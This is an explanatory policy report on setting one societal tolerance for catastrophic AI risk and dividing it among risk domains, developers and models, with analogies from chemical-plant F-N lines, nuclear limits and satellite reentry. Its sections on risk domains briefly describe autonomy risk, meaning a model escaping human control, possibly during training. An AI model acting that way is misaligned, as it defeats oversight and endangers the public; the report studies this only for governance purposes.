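# Dividing a total societal tolerance for AI risk among risk domains, models and developers

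## What does it mean to set one tolerance for AI risk and divide it?

Aggregate tolerance for AI risk is the highest total level of catastrophic risk from all AI systems that a society will accept over a stated period. The idea concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train and sell. A society that wants the benefits of these models could set a figure for the chance of disaster it will accept, then divide that figure among kinds of disaster, companies and individual models.

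In nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report from a European think tank. The agencies weigh a technology's benefits against the harm it could do, and developers must then show that their products are safe enough. The literature on AI offers definitions and parts of a method, but almost no complete scheme for dividing a total risk tolerance.

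### Risk, tolerance and budget

Safety engineers use "risk" more narrowly than most people do. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this definition to AI. Under it, a 1% chance of a pandemic is a much greater risk than a 1% chance of a day-long power cut.

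The percentage also needs a time period, because a tolerance of 1% a month allows far more risk than 1% a century. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, uses a monthly hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up over time. At 1% a month, the hazard over a year is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If the monthly hazard stays the same for five years, the probability reaches about 45%.

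Severity needs a cut-off too, and cut-offs vary widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the AI company xAI sets its cut-off for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which makes its threshold for deaths 10,000 times lower than the survey's.

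A society can state its aggregate tolerance for AI risk once the probability, severity and period are fixed. That tolerance becomes a risk budget when it is divided into shares that sum to no more than the total. Each share goes to one risk domain, model or developer. Simply adding the risks is a cautious way to track the total, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

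The authority may hold back part of the budget as a reserve for risks that no one has yet identified and for companies that have not yet entered the field. This reserve differs from a safety margin, which a developer keeps inside its own limit in case its estimates are wrong or its safeguards work less well than it thought.

A share of the total tolerance still has to be turned into a limit that a company can check. One way is to set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability of a given harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Developers cannot measure such a probability directly, so they usually substitute a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. This substitution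 takes some care because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, a dangerous ability is a source of risk, and a test score is only one input to an estimate of how likely and how bad the harm would be.

### Three risk domains

A risk domain is a class of catastrophic harm that analysts assess separately. The three most discussed domains are bioweapon misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026).

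Biological misuse means using an AI system to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The help may come from knowledge the model learned in training or, as Campos and colleagues note, from material it takes in during use.

Cyber misuse means using AI to attack computer systems, for instance by finding weaknesses in software or writing malicious code. Such an attack becomes catastrophic when it disables something a great many people depend on, such as a power grid, or does economic damage on a similar scale.

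Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system causes catastrophe by acting against or outside human control, even without a malicious user. According to Gan, more capable models pose more of this risk because they are more likely to develop unintended aims and are harder to contain.

### A total for society, a test for one model

Campos and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI define risk tolerance as "the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems". They write that regulators should, in principle, set it through democratically legitimate processes. They point to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, limits catastrophic accidents to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

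AI had no regulator in that position when they wrote, so they ask developers to set and publish their own tolerance in the meantime, after consulting the public and taking any available guidance from regulators. Their glossary accordingly defines the tolerance as the level of risk that "society or AI developers" will accept.

The developer applies the tolerance, regardless of who sets it. It first models how a harm could occur, as a series of steps whose probabilities it can estimate. From this analysis it derives paired limits on two kinds of measurable signal. Key risk indicators measure danger, and the most important are a model's scores on tests of particular abilities. Key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. Once a model crosses the limit on a risk indicator, its safeguards have to meet the matching limit on the control indicator. If they cannot, the developer has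 to stop development until they can. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk limit and the control limit determines the third.

In the paper's fictional example, a developer must maintain a particular level of security if its model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The developer's modelling shows that this level of security will keep the risk of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can hardly link a test score and a level of security to a level of risk in this way.

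They also describe the tolerance as a "budget" that developers may "spend" as they build models. For example, a company that wants to improve its models' coding might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyber misuse.

The tolerance covers all AI systems together, but the Cybench score is for one model that one company has tested, so somewhere along this chain a total for society has become a limit for a company. All developers may share a single budget, in which case each needs to know how much the others have used, and somebody has to keep track of the total. Or each developer may have its own budget, in which case the risk to society depends on the number of developers and the size of their budgets, and somebody has to set those budgets so that together they fit the tolerance. Campos and colleagues wrote their framework for use inside a single company and do not choose between these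 readings. Their aviation example does not settle the question either, because one accident per billion flight hours is a rate, and the number of accidents it permits in a year grows with the amount of flying.

Touzet and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier framework, outline a larger role for the regulator. Developers would model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a predefined societal tolerance before certifying a system for deployment. The paper deliberately leaves the level of that tolerance to policymakers. This arrangement would at least bring every developer's results to the same office, which is necessary for adding them up.

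### Three steps from the total to a model

To compare a company's test results with society's total tolerance, somebody has to divide that total down to the level at which companies run their tests. The total is divided among risk domains, then each domain's share among developers, and then each developer's share among its models. The table illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures for a society that tolerates a 1% chance of AI catastrophe a year.

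| Step | Invented example | What the rule has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Total to domains | 1% becomes 0.3% for biological misuse, 0.2% for cyber misuse, 0.3% for autonomy risk and 0.2% in reserve | How to weigh one kind of catastrophe against another |
| Domains to developers | The 0.3% for biological misuse becomes 0.12%, 0.09% and 0.06% for three companies, with 0.03% kept for newcomers | What entitles a company to a larger share |
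| Developers to models | The first company's 0.12% becomes 0.05% for each of two models on sale and 0.02% for one it uses only internally | What counts as a separate model, and who gets the share of a model that the company withdraws |

Each step needs its own rule, because a good rule for one may be useless for another. A company's size might matter a great deal when dividing the tolerance among companies, but it is hard to see why it should matter when dividing the total among domains, which requires a judgment about harms. The last division takes place inside a company. A society might reasonably leave it to the company, which knows its own plans better than any regulator does, as long as the shares add up to no more than the company's total.

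The table includes the model for internal use because a budget that covered only products on the market would miss part of autonomy risk. An aircraft endangers people once it flies, but Campos and colleagues observe that an AI system could escape control while its developer is still training it.

The order of the steps also determines who makes each choice. Under the scheme in the table, society decides how much biological risk and how much cyber risk to accept before any company receives a share. In the framework of Campos and colleagues, each developer makes that choice for itself, with expert advice, based on the benefits it expects and its strategic priorities. A company that specialised in coding could then take a larger cyber risk, and the national mix of risks would result from the companies' separate choices.

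Parts of this scheme already appear in writing about AI. Gan reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for outside assessors to estimate each company's risk and for the government to cap it. These caps on developers would be shares only if the government derived them from a total. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk continuously, does use shares of a total. It sets maximum risks for an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, adds the three to get a total budget, and requires the system's overall risk to stay within it. However, that budget belongs to one organisation, and the shares go to technical components.

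### Setting a limit and attributing a risk

People also speak of "dividing" risk when they mean attribution, which is working out how much each cause contributed to a risk that already exists or that a model predicts. The result is a fact about causes, whereas a society that divides a limit in advance is deciding what it will permit.

Even when every number is known, the share of a risk attributed to each cause can depend on the order in which the causes are removed. In Gan's model, three companies racing each other face a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a common rule on how much computing power they put into research would lower it to about 6%. These are scenario figures, not estimates of the real danger. The gap of 69 percentage points arises because the companies are competing for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Removing competition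 first attributes 91% of the gap to competition and 9% to the other cause, while removing the other cause first attributes only 39% to competition. Averaging over both orders is a reasonable convention, and it attributes 65% of the gap to competition.

Attributing risk and dividing a limit follow different rules. Attributed parts have to add up to the whole risk, because an attribution has to explain all of it, but shares of a limit can add up to less than the limit, and will if some of it is held in reserve. An attribution also doesn't entitle anyone to a share of the limit. If cyber misuse turned out to cause half of today's AI risk, a society might give it half the limit, or it might decide to cut cyber misuse first.

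A working budget would still need both limits and estimates. After the limits are set, somebody has to estimate how much of the actual risk to attribute to each holder of a share. *CENTRY* has both, with a fixed maximum for each component and a running estimate of how much of the budget each one is using.

### What developers do at present

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers currently decide most questions of acceptable risk by capability thresholds. They apply these thresholds to one risk domain and one model at a time. This is a per-model rule, meaning that it accepts or rejects a model regardless of how many others exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a first set of company frameworks, which cover broadly similar risks but sort them into different tiers.

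Many developers also look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues found that baselines vary between companies and that methods for judging a system's combined risks remain underdeveloped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most company frameworks included some qualitative description of unacceptable outcomes, but no company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability.

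## How large could the total be, and in what unit would it be stated?

Regulators of chemical plants have long set limits on how often a disaster of a given size may happen, and their method is the obvious starting point for setting a total for AI. These limits cover societal risk, the risk of events that harm many people at once, which regulators treat separately from the risk to any one person.

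TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a new car with a technical fault that gives each car a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fatal accident. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the fault would kill one person a century on average. With 10 million, it would kill 100 people a year, and the public may no longer accept it, even though the risk to each driver is the same.

The gap is even wider for AI. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy statement by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats a one in a million chance of death per year as a very low risk for any one person. If AI exposed all 8 billion people to that risk, it would kill an average of 8,000 people a year, the same average as a catastrophe that kills a million people every 125 years. A limit on individual risk could therefore permit disasters that hardly anyone would call acceptable.

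### F-N curves and criterion lines

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity by ten. A criterion line is a limit drawn on the same graph. If a site's curve rises above the line at any point, the regulator judges the risk unacceptable.

A regulator fixes a straight criterion line by choosing an anchor and a slope. The anchor is a point on the line that sets the permitted frequency, F₀, of accidents with N₀ or more deaths. The slope, −a, determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. The permitted frequency for N or more deaths is then F₀ × (N₀/N)^a. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare, so frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on the line, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*.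 With a slope of −2, an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare.

In Britain, HSE proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical plant one company controls at one location. It derives from a political decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

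The policy statement gives no slope. Inspectors who applied it to chemical sites assumed a slope of −1, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn.

The Dutch line is steeper. Under a decree published in Staatsblad (2004), the Dutch official gazette, authorities that license hazardous sites had to compare each site with three values: 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. The permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, N, giving a slope of −2. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) found that European practice had converged on this line.

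A hypothetical fuel depot has three possible accidents. One kills 10 people and happens once in 2,000 years, one kills 100 and happens once in 20,000 years, and one kills 1,000 and happens once in a million years. For each number of deaths, the curve shows the combined frequency of all accidents that kill at least that many people.

| Deaths | The depot, per year | British anchor with slope −1 | Dutch line |
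|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The depot's risk is below the British line and above the Dutch line at every death toll. It exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of 55 at ten deaths and 1,000 at a thousand.

Neither country applied its line as an absolute limit. HSE calls its criteria guidelines, and its later guidance for chemical sites states a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. The Dutch values were for orientation and left municipalities some discretion, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials. An evaluation had found that F-N curves did not fit how administrators and citizens think about danger, so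 the government decided to replace them with "attention areas", zones around a site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The new rules took effect on 1 January 2024 (Staatscourant, 2025). A total for AI on an F-N graph could be just as hard to explain to the people who have to approve it.

### Extending the lines to a million deaths

One definition of AI catastrophe in use starts at a million deaths, which is 20,000 times the British anchor of 50 deaths. With a slope of −1, the permitted frequency falls by the same factor, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100 million per year. With a slope of −2, it falls by a factor of 400 million (20,000 squared), to 5 in 10 trillion per year. The table adds an intermediate slope and the Dutch line.

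| Line | 50 or more deaths | 1,000 or more | 1 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| British anchor, slope −1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| British anchor, slope −1.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 14 billion |
| British anchor, slope −2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| Dutch line, slope −2 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

At this distance from the anchor, the slope has far more effect than the anchor. If ministers had accepted ten times as much risk at Canvey Island, every figure in the first three rows would be ten times as high. Changing the slope from −1 to −2 lowers the figure for a million deaths by a factor of 20,000. For Dutch roads, railways and waterways that carry dangerous goods, Staatsblad (2013) gives an anchor ten times as high as the one for fixed sites, with the same slope. The resulting limit for a million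 deaths would still be only 1 in 100 trillion.

The slope expresses how much worse people think one large disaster is than many small ones, so engineers cannot determine the right slope by measurement, though they can estimate how often a tank will burst. With a slope of −1, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill ten people each, which would also kill 1,000 people in all. With a slope of −2, it counts the same as 10,000 of the smaller accidents, which would kill 100,000.

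There is a case for giving larger accidents some extra weight. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving describes the risk of group deaths as a measure of how far an accident would disrupt society, and a country that can absorb many small accidents may not be able to absorb an enormous one. That argument is stronger for a million deaths than for 50. But it doesn't settle whether the slope should be −1.2 or −2, and for a million deaths those two slopes give results that differ by a factor of nearly 3,000.

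Neither line was meant for events of this size. The largest accidents in the Dutch decree have 1,000 or more deaths. HSE warns that its criteria may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, because those risks are too different from the risks of an industrial installation. Both lines also apply to a single site, so a national total would need another step, which other industries have handled in several ways.

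Regulators disagree widely even about accidents within their experience. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The figures for a million deaths therefore show how sensitive the answer is, but they are poor evidence of what Britain or the Netherlands would accept from AI.

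### Do criterion lines give consistent decisions?

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object to the whole method, arguing that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two invented cases, both using the British anchor with a slope of −1, show how this can happen.

Plant A has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 per year. The line is at 1 in 10,000 for that size, so the plant fails. Plant B has four possible accidents, which would kill 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people. Its curve is 10% below the line at each of those sizes, so it passes, even though it would kill an average of 0.033 people a year, nearly three times plant A's 0.012. The test depends only on the worst point of the curve, so it does not count the risk that plant B has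 at every other size.

In the second case, officials have to choose between two designs. The first would kill 10 people with a frequency of 1.5 in 1,000 per year, and the second would kill 1,000 people with a frequency of 1.5 in 100,000 per year. Each is 50% over the line, so both are intolerable. Now suppose the officials toss a coin to decide which to build. Before the toss, each accident is half as likely as it would be if they had already chosen that design. The combined curve is then under the line at every point, so the coin toss passes the test even though both designs fail it.

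Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, which an analyst calculates by multiplying the harm of each possible accident by its frequency and adding the results. If harm is the number of deaths, both designs and the coin toss come to 0.015 deaths per year, and the paradox disappears. The analyst can still treat large disasters as especially bad by giving the thousandth death in an accident more weight than the first.

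Regulators have partly accepted this view. HSE told its inspectors that research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight by formula, and that they should prefer to use the expected number of deaths. Dutch policy has used both approaches. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, the criteria for industrial sites gave large accidents extra weight, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences weighted every death equally.

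Expected harm also has a weakness as a basis for a total. HSE points out that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk, whereas society regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits. An aggregate tolerance is by definition an upper bound, which a society could set by capping either expected harm or the probability of one defined catastrophe. The second option avoids the coin-toss paradox because it has only one pass-or-fail threshold. Its drawback is that it treats an event that kills a million people the same as one that kills everybody.

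### Choosing the unit

The same tolerance can look generous or strict depending on the unit used to state it. With a slope of −1, the British anchor gives a 1 in 100 million chance per year of an event that kills a million people, or about 1 in a million over a century. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 per year, the same as for a machine that kills one person every hundred years on average.

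A yearly figure is the easiest to check, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle of AI companies. But they also warn that someone using a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years, so the harm would fall outside the period the company assessed. A yearly limit would therefore have to count the later harm that models released that year make possible.

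A society can add deaths to other damage in money terms, but it must first put a price on a life. HSE used about £1.65 million for each death prevented, in 2008 prices, so a million deaths would be valued at £1.65 trillion. If the chance of that loss is 1 in 100 million per year, the expected loss is £16,500 per year. With a slope of −2, the chance is 5 in 10 trillion per year and the expected loss is less than £1 per year. No ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support spending much to avoid losses that small. Anyone who favours such strict limits must believe that a catastrophe is far worse than the sum of its deaths, for example because it could end a civilisation.

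Existing definitions of AI catastrophe imply a dollar value per death, probably by accident. xAI's cut-off of one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage equates one death with $10 million, while the expert survey that used a million deaths or $100 billion equates one death with $100,000. Stating a total in both deaths and dollars would require choosing an exchange rate between them.

The total must also specify the area it covers. American nuclear rules limit societal risk for people within 50 miles of a power plant, but Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world, because companies sell their models globally and a cyberattack can strike anywhere. National totals would not be enough to keep the world safe, because the risks they allow add up. If ten countries each allowed their own companies a 1 in 100 million chance of a global catastrophe, everyone would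 face a chance of up to 1 in 10 million.

Finally, a society has to choose a baseline to measure the risk against. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase that AI causes, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They find it unclear whether the baseline should include today's AI systems. For an aggregate tolerance, the baseline should exclude them, because the total has to count the risk from existing systems too.

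### Figures suggested for AI

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other fields have set their risk tolerances in three ways: by looking at the risks people already take in activities such as driving, by copying other industries, and by weighing costs and benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries. Few figures have been published for AI, and most of those illustrate a method.

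Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the clearest proposal. In 2025 he asked AI companies for proof that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control of their systems to 1 in 100 million, and compared this to the requirements for nuclear reactors. American reactor limits are looser. CFG gives them as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. But losing control of a powerful AI could be much worse than a meltdown. Russell did not say whether his figure is for each company or for all of them together.

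Russell's figure happens to equal the extended British limit for a million deaths. If loss of control meant the death of all 8 billion people, that limit would be only about 1 in 800 billion per year. Russell's proposal is therefore much less strict than it looks when compared with the rules for chemical plants.

Stanford economist Charles Jones approaches the question by weighing costs and benefits in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% per year and brings a 1% annual risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run AI before stopping and keeping the gains. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

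In Jones's model, the acceptable risk of extinction from AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility, where a standard measure of risk aversion equals 1), society should run AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If it loses value somewhat faster, with that measure at 2, society should stop after four or five years, at a cumulative risk of about 4%. As with the criterion lines, one parameter about values changes the result more than most facts could. These figures are illustrations based on assumed growth and danger, and Jones does not offer them as limits.

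There is even less reason to treat other AI figures, such as the limit in Campos and colleagues' fictional example, as totals. Koessler and colleagues mention a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon to illustrate the risk a company might accept by releasing a model. They do not propose a level for an actual threshold.

The two serious candidates are far apart, since the 1% annual risk that Jones's society accepts while it runs AI is a million times Russell's limit. Part of the gap arises because Jones counts AI's benefits in full and Russell's figure leaves them out. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a systematic cost-benefit analysis, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. They describe how maritime regulators did one by taking the ratio of benefit to risk in aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying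 it to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since it would miss many of the gains from scientific advances.

### Who may choose the total

Elected ministers decided what risk was tolerable at Canvey Island, after a debate in Parliament. Koessler and colleagues similarly regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds for AI. They add that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they develop or release a model.

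Experts on AI policy are less willing to leave it to governments. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, mostly from a network run by the OECD, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
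| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents agreed more strongly with the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) than with almost any other statement in the survey, which fits the low ratings for companies.

They gave mild and nearly equal support to expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis as methods (all about +0.6), and were neutral on using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). They also wanted input from the general public (+0.66), though less than from academics (+1.43) or civil society organisations (+1.28). Some worried that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That worry is reasonable for capability tests, but the slope of a criterion line is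 a judgement about how bad disasters are, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority over that judgement.

None of the survey's 98 statements concerned a total risk tolerance for all AI systems. In the closest results, respondents rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and wanted different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (+1.22). They might accept a total with separate shares for separate harms, but probably not a single number for everything. Schuett and colleagues caution that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

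Respondents favoured thresholds that are the same across countries (+1.14), which raises a problem of accountability. A government that accepted a risk of global catastrophe from its own AI companies would be accepting it for billions of people who cannot vote that government out, whereas the ministers who accepted the risk at Canvey Island answered to the people who lived beside the refineries.

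## Why can models that each pass their own test add up to an unacceptable total?

Once a society has chosen a total tolerance for AI risk, it has to keep the combined risk of all models in use within that total. The rules developers currently apply cannot ensure this, because they test each model separately. Every company could apply its rule honestly, and every model could pass, while the combined risk was many times what society had agreed to.

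### How small risks add up

Let p be the probability that one model causes a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that it does not is 1 − p. If n models carry the same risk and fail independently of one another, the probability that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one does is whatever remains:

total = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With two models, this is 2p − p². The 2p is the sum of the two risks, and p² is the chance that both models cause a catastrophe in the same year, which plain addition counts twice. If p is 1 in 100,000, p² is 1 in 10 billion, which is too small to matter. With n models, the total is close to n × p as long as n × p is small. When many small risks add up to 10%, the true probability is about 9.5%, but when they add up to 60%, it is about 45%.

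In this invented example, a society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of AI catastrophe per year. To be careful, its regulator allows each model only a tenth of that, 1 in 100,000 per year, in each of the three risk domains. Companies release 40 models, each carrying exactly the risk allowed.

The society now faces 120 separate risks of 1 in 100,000 per year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99999^120, or about 1.2 in 1,000, which is twelve times the tolerance. If nothing changes for ten years, the chance rises to about 1.2%. Yet every company can truthfully say that its model's risk in each domain is a tenth of what society accepts.

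The regulator can use the same formula to find a limit that would have kept the total within the tolerance. If T is the tolerance and n is now the number of separate risks, the limit for each model in each domain is 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n). This is close to T/n, so a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 divided among 120 risks gives a limit of about 8 in 10 million for each.

### Four ways the total can grow

The corrected limit was calculated for 40 models and three domains. If either number goes up, the limit no longer keeps the total risk within the tolerance. The table starts from the regulator's original limit of 1 in 100,000 and changes one factor at a time.

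| Case | Risk the rule permits | Compared with the tolerance for the same period |
|---|---|---|
| 40 models, three domains, one year | 1.2 in 1,000 | 12 times |
| 80 models | 2.4 in 1,000 | 24 times |
| A fourth domain with the same limit | 1.6 in 1,000 | 16 times |
| Ten years | 12 in 1,000 | 12 times |
| Each model sold as three products, each with its own test | 3.6 in 1,000 | 36 times |

At the original limit, three models fit within the tolerance, but a fourth takes the total past it. A stricter limit would make room for more models, but for any limit above zero, some number of models will still exceed the tolerance. To keep the total within the tolerance, the regulator would also have to cap the number of models or tighten the limit whenever the number rose. If it tightened the limit, a model that passed last year could fail this year without having changed.

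Analysts can increase the number of domains by assessing some kind of harm separately. For example, if they split cyber misuse into attacks on power grids and attacks on banks, and give each the limit that used to cover all cyber misuse, the permitted cyber risk doubles even though no model has become more dangerous.

After ten years, the society in the example is still over its tolerance by a factor of twelve, because a yearly tolerance accumulates along with the risk. But a longer period makes it easier to see what a small yearly limit amounts to. A fleet of 100 American reactors, all exactly at their core-damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, would have an 18% chance of at least one damaged core in 20 years. The number of models also grows over time if companies keep old ones in service when they release new ones.

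The last row of the table is the most awkward for a regulator, because companies can triple the permitted risk merely by changing what they count as one model. A new version can also double the permitted risk if the old one stays in use and each has its own allowance. If the new version replaces the old one, the total stays the same.

Measuring marginal risk against a company's own previous model creates a slower version of this problem. Suppose each version passes if it adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the biological risk of the one before. Ten successive versions could each pass and together add 1 in 10,000, which would use up the society's entire tolerance in one domain.

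In spaceflight, whether satellites stay within a safety limit can depend on whether they are counted as one system or two. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) calculates how many satellites a constellation, meaning a fleet that works as one system, can have before fragments from collisions multiply without limit. The operator Eutelsat has one constellation of 637 satellites, OneWeb, and plans another of 528. Each is below its limit, but together they exceed the limit for a single system. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, and the combined system passes if the satellites last eight years instead of five.

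Lewis criticises national regulators for judging the risk of a single satellite and neglecting the constellation it belongs to. *A simplified engineering algorithm*, a 2026 study, rates the collision risk of a single Starlink satellite, one of thousands that SpaceX operates, as low, with a score of 0.09. It rates the collective risk as very high, with a score of 30.

But Lewis's test has the same gap at the level of constellations. It assesses each constellation as if nothing else were in orbit, which Lewis acknowledges is optimistic. Several constellations could each pass even if their combined risk is unacceptable.

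### Satellites that pass one at a time

Satellites also endanger people on the ground when they fall back to Earth, and regulators have used a per-object limit on this risk for more than two decades. A 2001 US government guideline says that an object disposed of by reentry should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing or injuring someone. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report requested by the US Congress, covers this history.

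The limit does not restrict how many objects may fall. If 100 objects re-enter in a year, all exactly at the limit, they will cause an average of one casualty per century, while 10,000 will cause an average of one per year. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recognised this weakness in 2019, when it said that international guidelines reflected the space traffic expected at the time they were written and might not be sufficient for the new constellations.

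The FAA commissioned its projection from The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, which assumed that companies would build all 12 of the large constellations they had proposed as of March 2021. In 2035 there would then be 54,902 satellites in orbit, and 9,818 of them would reach the end of their lives and re-enter that year. The analysts estimated how much debris from each satellite would reach the ground with enough energy to hurt someone, then multiplied this by the population density under its orbit.

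The total came to 0.61 expected casualties per year, or roughly one person every two years. Dividing it by the number of re-entries gives an average of about 6 in 100,000 per satellite, almost 40% below the limit. The average satellite would therefore pass its test, but the worldwide risk would be more than eight times the 0.072 casualties per year that the same analysts estimated for 2021.

The FAA report also wrongly describes the 0.61 as a 61% chance that someone would be killed. The figure is an expected number of casualties, not a probability, and it includes injuries. Pardini and Anselmo, in *The risk on the ground and in the airspace* (2026), convert expected casualties into a probability with the same formula used to convert a hazard into a probability. An expected 0.61 casualties therefore means a probability of 1 − e^(−0.61), or about 46%, that at least one person would be killed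 or injured.

Two American agencies could regulate the total, but neither did when the report appeared. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, applied the limit to each spacecraft separately, and the FAA points out that this does not account for cumulative risk. Government guidance from 2019 says that operators of large constellations should limit their cumulative risk, but the passage gives no number. The FAA reviews the satellites carried on the launches it licenses, but it would need a new rule to cover the cumulative danger from re-entries, and it said it would not pursue one if the FCC acted first. Such a rule also could not cover satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad.

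When the FCC asked for comments on limiting cumulative risk, companies that had or planned large constellations preferred a test for each spacecraft, while those without large constellations preferred to count the total risk. The FAA listed practical difficulties with an annual limit. The agency in charge would have to decide whether to allocate the allowable risk first come, first served or split it equally among that year's applicants, and whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it is forecast to re-enter, which may be very uncertain.

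### Does the debris burn up?

SpaceX rejected the projection within days. Its Starlink satellites accounted for more than 85% of the projected risk, and in an October 2023 letter the company called the claims "preposterous, unjustified and inaccurate". It said that its satellites burn up completely, and that the analysis did not apply to them because it drew on older designs such as Iridium satellites. Jones (2023), in *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people*, notes that more than 350 Starlink satellites had already come down with no reports of debris reaching the ground, which gives SpaceX's position some support.

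The FAA had allowed for this possibility. Its report says that if SpaceX is right, the increase over the current risk will be minimal, and that it would be worth finding out definitively.

In a later technical paper, Starlink put the risk from its newest type of satellite at less than 1 in 100 million. If that figure held for all of the roughly 8,400 Starlink satellites that the FAA expected to re-enter in 2035, the whole year's re-entries would cause fewer than 0.0001 expected casualties, which is within the limit for a single object.

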